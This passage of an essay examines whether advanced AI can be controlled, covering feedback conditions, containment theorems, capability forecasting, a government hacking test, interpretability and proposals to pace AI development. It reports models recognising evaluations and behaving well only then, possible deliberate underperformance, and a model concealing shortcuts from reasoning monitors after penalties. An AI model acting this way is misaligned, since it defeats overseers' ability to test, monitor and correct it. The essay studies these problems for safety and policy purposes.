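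Anaesthetists manage because they can predict the drugs' effects and measure them as they go. In the 1960s, researchers defined a standard dose for inhaled anaesthetics as the concentration at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon makes a cut. An anaesthetist can start from that figure, watch the patient's breathing and blood pressure, and adjust the dose within minutes.

Patients died while doctors learned to do this. In January 1848, a few months after doctors began to use chloroform, a 15-year-old English girl named Hannah Greener died under it while having a toenail removed. Doctors could learn from such deaths because each error affected only one patient and they could see that something had gone wrong. But the patient did not survive the error, so whether trial and error is acceptable depends partly on who the errors harm.

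### When trial and error works

Conant and Ashby point out that a regulator that reacts to errors can never remove them entirely, because it needs an error to react to. For example, a centre in a cow's brain increases heat production when the cow's blood gets colder, but the blood has to cool first. The cow also has nerves in its skin that sense cold air and trigger heating before its blood cools. Conant and Ashby call this cause-controlled regulation and consider it better than reacting to errors. It works only if the regulator already has the right response to the cause, through evolution, learning or design.

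This reconciles the theorems with the thermostats. People can rely on feedback without much understanding if three conditions hold:

1. The errors are survivable.
2. People can see them.
3. The errors grow more slowly than people can correct them.

If any of these fails, people have to prevent the error instead of reacting to it, which requires knowing in advance what causes it or how large it could get.

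The conditions are connected. Suppose an error grows by doubling at regular intervals, from the size at which people first notice it to the largest size they can survive. Then:

time available = doubling time × log₂(largest survivable error / smallest visible error)

If people notice an error at size 1 and can survive it up to size 100, it can double about 6.6 times before it reaches that limit. The table shows how many times they can try to fix it in that time if each attempt takes 14 days and a failed attempt changes nothing.

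| Error doubles every | Time available | Complete attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 199 days | 14 |
| 7 days | 47 days | 3 |
| 2 days | 13 days | 0 |

People who get 14 attempts can start with very little understanding, because they can learn from 13 failures. If they get none, they need to have the right response ready before the error appears. How much understanding control requires therefore depends on how fast errors grow, as well as on how complicated the system is.

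Better monitoring helps less when the error grows faster. If people notice the error at a tenth of the size, they gain 3.3 doublings in which to correct it. That is another 100 days if the error doubles every 30 days, but less than a week if it doubles every 2 days. Halving either the error's growth rate or the time each correction attempt takes would double the number of attempts people have time for. If each attempt took 2 days, they would have time for six even in the fastest case.

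In a self-improving AI, the doubling time of an error could shrink. If the first doubling takes 7 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 47 days in the table become about 35, enough for only two attempts. AI might speed up corrections too, so the outcome depends on whether errors or corrections speed up sooner. The formula applies to errors that compound, such as a flaw that one model passes on to the successor it helps to train. Many AI errors don't grow, such as a wrong answer to a factual question, and trial and error works well for those.

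The formula also assumes that the measurement reflects the error. If a thermostat's sensor hangs next to the radiator, its readings will look fine while the rest of the room stays cold. People have no time to correct an error they can't see, however slowly it grows.

The condition that errors be survivable may matter most. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Fermi's understanding with preventing a disaster in Chicago, but they don't conclude that the risk of surprises made it wrong to run the experiment. In the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that it couldn't have destroyed the human species, and that the war arguably justified the risk of contaminating part of a city. Their objection to building superintelligence rests on the claim that a comparable surprise would leave nobody to learn from it. Someone who expects AI errors to be survivable, as boiler explosions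 were, can accept their reasoning about Fermi and still favour trial and error.

### Systems more capable than their overseers

Unlike a room, an AI system may plan ahead, and may do so better than the people who oversee it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he can't predict the chess moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, because if he could, he could play as well as Kasparov. But he can confidently predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster.

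Chess players make such predictions with numbers. In the standard rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 10 points out of every 11. The ratings come entirely from past results, so the forecast requires no knowledge of how either player thinks.

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he expects to arrive. To expect this, he has to know that the friend wants to get him there and is able to. A reader of the essay replied that this isn't strange, since a thermostat has the same property. If it is set to 20 degrees, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

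To oversee a stronger AI, people would need to know its aim. They know a thermostat's target because they choose it. If they also knew what an AI was aiming for, and it was something they wanted, they wouldn't have to predict its actions. If they were wrong about its aim, greater ability would make a bad outcome more likely. The AI's early actions might not reveal the mistake, because different aims may require the same actions for most of the way.

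Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, develops the point by comparing Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities you would give to each of Deep Blue's moves. Playing against either program, you would be equally uncertain about its next move. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your chances of winning fall. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the move is probably a blunder.

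It is hard to control a stronger system by approving its actions one at a time. When a weak system does something that looks odd, it is usually a mistake that the overseer can correct. An odd action by a strong system may instead be a better idea than the overseer's own, or a step towards something the overseer would never allow, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

Arbital argues that people can know some things about agents smarter than themselves. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could infer that it moved electricity efficiently, even without knowing what the electricity was for. Smarter agents also stop being unpredictable in domains that are simple and closed enough. Even a brilliant player can't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can learn the best reply to every move.

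Keeping a stronger system within bounds is therefore sometimes easier than predicting it. Kasparov's moves are unpredictable, but all of them are legal, and a list of the legal moves in any position fits on a page. No such list exists for an AI agent with access to a company's computers. What the agent can do depends on software flaws that nobody has found yet, and a more capable system is more likely to find them before people do. To set bounds that hold, people have to understand the AI's surroundings at least as well as it does, or make those surroundings much simpler.

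### Can a program decide whether an AI is safe?

Some researchers argue that mathematics rules out control of a superintelligence altogether. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, base their argument on the halting problem, which is to decide for any program and input whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it for every case. The argument then goes:

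1. Suppose a checker could decide, for any program, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new one that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
4. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So no such checker exists.

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program. Perfect containment would then require deciding in advance whether each of its possible actions was harmful, which no procedure can do. In the 2021 journal version, they specify that "total containment" is impossible.

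The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. In the same way, engineers can prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it to be easy to check.

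A checker can also avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering "I don't know". If a company runs only the programs that its checker can prove safe, it will reject some harmless ones, but it doesn't have to solve the halting problem. Web browsers avoid the problem by restricting which files and devices a program can reach, so they can run code from strangers without working out everything it will do. Browsers do have security flaws, but these come from mistakes in particular programs, not from Turing's proof.

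Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or climate change couldn't be restricted this way. CSER answers that even very hard problems aren't arbitrary, and that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Neither side shows how much usefulness an AI would lose if its designers made it checkable, and the size of that loss matters far more in practice than the theorem.

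One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples has since turned out to support both sides. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. The record holder with five internal states stops after 47,176,870 steps, and in 2016 about 40 programs of the same size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved all of them and produced a computer-checked proof that the record can't be beaten. People have therefore resolved all of the about 17 trillion possible programs of that size, even though no general method exists for deciding whether a program stops. But this took decades, and these programs are far simpler than any AI model.

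In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI only from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve them. They say one of these properties should be that the system always stops. A typical neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. In principle, someone could check its output for every possible input. But even a 100-bit input, about a dozen characters of text, has more than 10^30 possible values, which is too many to check in practice.

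Their more practical suggestion is a filter. A second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This ensures that every output satisfies the judge, but the guarantee is only as good as the judge. If the output is a long piece of software, the judge may have to predict what that software will do, which is the original problem again. The guarantee that the system always stops is also weaker for an agent that can write and run programs. The network finishes every step, but the programs it starts may run forever unless the designers limit their running time.

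Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) go further than Alfonseca and colleagues. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, they argue from the same kind of mathematics that perfect alignment of sufficiently general AI is unattainable, and propose using AI agents with different aims to keep each other in check. In ten ethical debates among language models, they found that openly available models changed their positions more than commercial ones did. The debates show that some models are easier to influence than others, but they don't test whether a group of such models could restrain a far more capable one. The impossibility of perfect control also leaves open how good imperfect control could be.

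CSER concedes that an AI's consequences may be unpredictable in practice even if no theorem rules out predicting them. This matters for present-day models because they are produced by training rather than written to be checkable. To get around Alfonseca and colleagues' argument, developers would have to build AI differently or put it in surroundings simple enough to check.

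## What is known about AI capabilities, and controlling the pace instead

To control an AI system, people need to know roughly the limits of what it could do. Developers can forecast quite precisely how well their next model will predict text, but they often discover its new abilities only after training it. Some developers now want to limit how fast AI improves, partly to have more time to find out what their models can do.

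### Training loss and abilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens. The loss is 0.69 if the model always gives the right token a probability of 50%, and 0 if that probability is always 100%.

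Loss falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, C, for training:

loss = a / C^b + c

Developers estimate the constants a, b and c from small training runs. The constant c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. In 2023 OpenAI used this kind of formula to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Abilities are much harder to predict. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's internal figures for log-perplexity, another name for loss. The test data came from OpenAI's own code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The table combines these figures with the abilities listed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each loss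 into a typical probability for the right token.

| Loss | Typical probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in computer security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Not yet known |

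The difference between 37% and 47% compounds over a long text. For a passage of 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 typically gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times as high as GPT-3.5 does. But the loss figures don't show which abilities the improvement will bring. Pachocki writes that it wasn't obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

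Abilities seem to arrive suddenly partly because many tasks consist of a long series of steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Researchers who measured success on each step could anticipate this jump, but only if they knew what the steps were.

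Forecasts are better when models can already do part of the task. In early 2025 a team of security researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, judges the forecast largely right and argues that recent models follow long-term trends. That argument is reasonable for tests on which models already score 60%, but it helps little in forecasting a task that every model still fails, because there is no trend to extend when every score so far is zero.

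### A simulated network that fell early

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on 1 December 2026 that those two models then succeeded in every run they completed.

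The models started with access to the network but no password, and were asked to take control of the research department's Windows systems by obtaining the administrator's password in scrambled form. Earlier AISI networks had contained a deliberate weak route, but this one didn't, so the models had to do security research, including forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 per success, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

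GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. This is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, because a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time.

Real companies may be harder to attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A Windows security feature was also off, and a configuration error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The error may partly explain why the forecast failed, since it made the network easier to enter than its builders intended. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error doesn't explain why only the newer models got in.

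One test showed a change from never succeeding to always succeeding, but tests with partial credit show a smaller change. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. On a separate test using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones.

OpenAI had also given some warning in August, when it announced that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, based on preliminary tests. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". One way a model can reach the Critical level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. Because OpenAI had already built Astra when it ran these tests, the warning was useful for deciding how to release the model, but not whether to train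 it.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 8 months, a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, a 5.9-fold increase per year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the earlier projections.

### Why tests can miss an ability

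A successful test proves that a model can do something under the test's conditions, but a failed one may only mean that the testers needed more attempts, better tools or a larger budget. AISI thinks Astra is probably more capable than AISI's reported results show.

Token budgets can greatly affect test results. For its February estimate of the trend, AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many, so the smaller limit would have ended that run long before it succeeded.

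The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a dangerous task. Testers who try ten times will see no successes about 60% of the time, while an attacker who tries 60 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who accurately report ten failures could therefore still understate the danger.

Testers also have to ask the right questions to find a new ability. OpenAI noticed quickly when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems, because it had been giving its models such problems for over a year. In a field where nobody keeps a similar set of questions, users may be the first to discover a new ability.

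Tests are also less informative when models can recognise them. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is willing to sabotage its developer's work. They design a test in which a willing model would do so 90% of the time and an unwilling one never would. If the model passes, the chance that it is willing falls to about 1%. But if a willing model recognises 80% of such tests and behaves well in them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. If it recognises every test, the chance stays at 10% after a pass.

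More tests help only if they differ enough that the model doesn't recognize some of them as tests. If the same clue reveals that all of them are tests, a thousand passes provide little more evidence than one. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are evaluating or training them, and current methods of checking their aims to become less effective.

### Reading a model's internal workings

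Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model produces its behaviour by examining the numbers inside it. Their work could reduce dependence on tests, because a model that hides an intention might still have internal signs of it.

The individual numbers in a model's internal state are hard to interpret because each contributes to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network to express that state as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. They look at which texts activate a feature, then strengthen it to see what changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

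Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability research was in a race with AI's growing abilities. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts in the mid-sized model. He aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

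The essay also describes an encouraging exercise in which one Anthropic team planted a hidden flaw in a model and four other teams tried to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability. But the successful teams could also search the training data, and everyone knew there was a flaw to find. In an ordinary safety check, a team doesn't know whether a flaw exists, so if it finds nothing, it can't tell whether the model is sound or the tools missed something.

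Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful in his May 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He thinks interpretability is useful as one safeguard among several, but he doesn't expect it to give high confidence that a model is safe. The tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and that part may be the one that matters. When OpenAI replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a version built only from known features, performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

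Nanda's team had also found that a much simpler method, which looks for a single pattern associated with harmful requests, detected such requests better than features did. The team moved away from trying to explain whole models and towards methods that solve specific problems. It still sought some understanding of models, but gave up on the kind of complete account that would let developers list everything a model can do.

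Partial understanding has already improved some tests. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with recognising a test. Suppressing these patterns made the model misbehave more often in some situations, so its ordinary test results had been somewhat too good. The researchers could partly correct for this without understanding the rest of the model.

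Developers also monitor the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. The written reasoning is far easier to read than the model's internal numbers, but it may not match what the model does. In another 2025 study, Anthropic looked at how a model added two numbers. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model's explanation was that it had carried the one, the method taught in school.

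Training can widen the mismatch between what a model writes in its reasoning and what it does. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overstated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

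This happened in one run at one company, but the mechanism is simple enough to worry other developers. If a penalty depends on what the model writes, the model can avoid it by writing something else. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI better. His example of sufficient progress is a successor to monitoring written reasoning.

### Ways to limit the pace

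In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories said the world lacks such tools. They asked only for the ability to slow down. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also favour preparing in this way, because it would cost the government little even if the risks turned out to be small.

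Ord lists several restrictions on recursive self-improvement, including monitoring, a limit on monthly capability gains, pauses at set capability levels, and bans on particular methods. Companies could also report how long their development cycles take. If the reports included the date when each model began to help with research, outsiders could tell whether self-improvement was speeding up, though reporting wouldn't slow it down.

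Burtsev distinguishes measures that slow research from measures that change the feedback loop. Halving a company's research effort would only slow its research, whereas requiring people to approve each improvement that AI makes could lower the reproduction number, because fewer improvements would reach the next model. The table applies Burtsev's equation to the earlier example of a laboratory's lead, where the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes 6 months.

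| Measure | Reproduction number | Cycle | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 6 months | Doubles in 28 months |
| Halve all research effort | 1.5 | 6 months | Doubles in 45 months |
| Add 3 months to every cycle | 1.5 | 9 months | Doubles in 34 months |
| Let 40% fewer of AI's gains through | 0.9 | 6 months | Shrinks |

In this example, halving research effort slows the lead more than lengthening the cycle does. The reverse can be true when research is very fast. If cycles took one month and their length were the main limit, the fastest possible doubling would take about 1.7 months. Adding three months to every cycle would raise that to 6.8 months, while halving research effort would make little difference. A compulsory wait therefore matters most when the rest of the process is fast, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor.

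None of the measures stops progress completely, even if the reproduction number falls below 1. If the number is already below 1, as the estimates of 0.4 to 0.6 suggest, weakening the loop would mainly widen the margin below that threshold. Someone would have to estimate the number to know how wide the margin was.

### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people want). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident led to the decision, and that Anthropic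 will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic calls the rule an experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that would require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days and would let an agency extend the wait. The law would also require risk assessments, independent tests, and outside evaluators with almost the same access as employees.

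The AI Futures Project estimated how much these measures would achieve. The figures below are medians from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and are very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Delay one training run by 6 weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| Wait 14 days after each new model, throughout a takeoff | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
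| Wait 60–90 days after each improvement, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5–5 months later |

A six-week delay has such a small effect because the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's researchers can still look for better methods and use them when the run begins, so the delayed model may be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low.

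A similar calculation shows why a 14-day wait sets a company back by less than 14 days. Suppose that, compared with people working alone, the old model makes research 1.6 times as fast and the new one would make it twice as fast. In 14 days with the old model, the company does as much as it would have done in 11.2 days with the new one, so it loses 2.8 days. If the new model would instead make research four times as fast as people alone, the company loses 8.4 days. The company therefore loses more time when models improve in larger steps, and the losses add up over several generations of models.

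Anthropic's recent acceleration was very unlikely under the model behind these estimates, so the model's exact numbers may be wrong. But the six-week delay has little effect for a reason that doesn't depend on those numbers, which is that research continues while the training run is restricted. To have a larger effect, the delay would have to restrict the research too.

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison is a reasonable measure of what Anthropic gives up relative to its competitors, but a poor measure of how much time society gains, since a competitor that doesn't wait may reach the same capabilities first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is far too short and considers a case where six more generations of Claude lead to a critical level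 of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, even if nobody does useful work during them.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, and because he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks learning to build superintelligence safely would take many years, and favours pausing immediately and then trying to reach an international agreement. In July the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

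The US lead over China, which Amodei estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, limits what a purely American slowdown could achieve. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would already delay the automation of white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. That might be enough if the remaining safety problems need a few more months of careful engineering, but no rule that applies to only one country can provide a decade.

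### What a speed limit has to measure

People can limit the pace of AI development without understanding how AI works, but they need a way to measure that pace. Enforcing some limits takes only a calendar or a count of chips, while enforcing others depends on the same capability tests that failed to predict Astra.

| Rule | What someone has to measure | How a company could comply without slowing down much |
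|---|---|---|
| Wait before using a new model for research | When training ended, and what the model is doing | Call the work safety research, or the model a minor update |
| Cap computing power for research | How many chips are in use, and for what | Get more research out of each chip |
| Limit capability gains per month | The ability of unreleased models | Improve in areas the tests don't cover |
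| Pause at a set capability level | Whether a model has reached it | Test with small budgets or weak tools |

Caps on computing power avoid the difficulty of testing AI's abilities, and the AI Futures Project prefers them to capability thresholds. But the pace also depends on algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same chips can do three times as much AI research a year later, so a regulator who wanted to hold research constant would have to cut the cap by two-thirds each year. Published estimates of efficiency growth run from 1.5 to 10 times a year. If the true rate were 10, research would still grow 3.3-fold a year despite those cuts, and if it were 1.5, research would fall by half each year. A fixed cap would avoid this calculation but would allow more research every year.

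Amodei prefers capability thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that an expert agency would set them, and that his essay gives no values. Their main advantage over a cap is that they focus on dangerous systems and leave others alone. However, a threshold set at the ability to break into the Zero Energy network would have given no warning with GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra would already have been past it. A lower threshold, based on partial success in easier attacks, would give more warning but also stop some models that turned out to be harmless.

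A monthly limit needs an even more accurate measurement. Suppose the limit is 1.5 points a month on a capability index, and a company improves at twice that rate. If the difference between two test scores can be off by 3 points, the company's excess of 1.5 points after one month is within the error. After four months the excess is 6 points and hard to dispute, but by then the company has made eight months of permitted progress. Regulators could shorten this delay by testing more carefully, but repeating the tests would not help if the models were deliberately doing badly.

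Pachocki proposes avoiding this problem by setting limits on loss. Developers could agree to stop at, say, 0.7 without knowing which abilities come next. They can forecast the loss before training and measure it without needing the model to cooperate in an interview or exam. Pachocki hasn't proposed a first limit or a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

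The weakness of a limit on loss is that loss measures only the first stage of making a model. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in that time through later stages of training and models that reason at length. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, they could have made nearly all of that progress without breaking the agreement.

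Loss figures from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900. If the first has a loss of 0.8, the second has 0.89. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character on a shared text, but they would have to keep that text secret so nobody could train on it. Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph may come from how the company measured it.

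Outsiders also need a way to check that a company is following its own rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date and that nobody outside will see training begin. Outsiders have some reason to believe the delay is real, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The 14-day wait is harder to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

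Evaluators inside the companies could check dates, chip records and what each model is working on without explaining how it works internally. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. Giving evaluators access is an easier problem than interpretability, since the companies already have the records. To decide how long a wait should be, the evaluators would also need estimates of how quickly the models were improving and how long the safety work would take.
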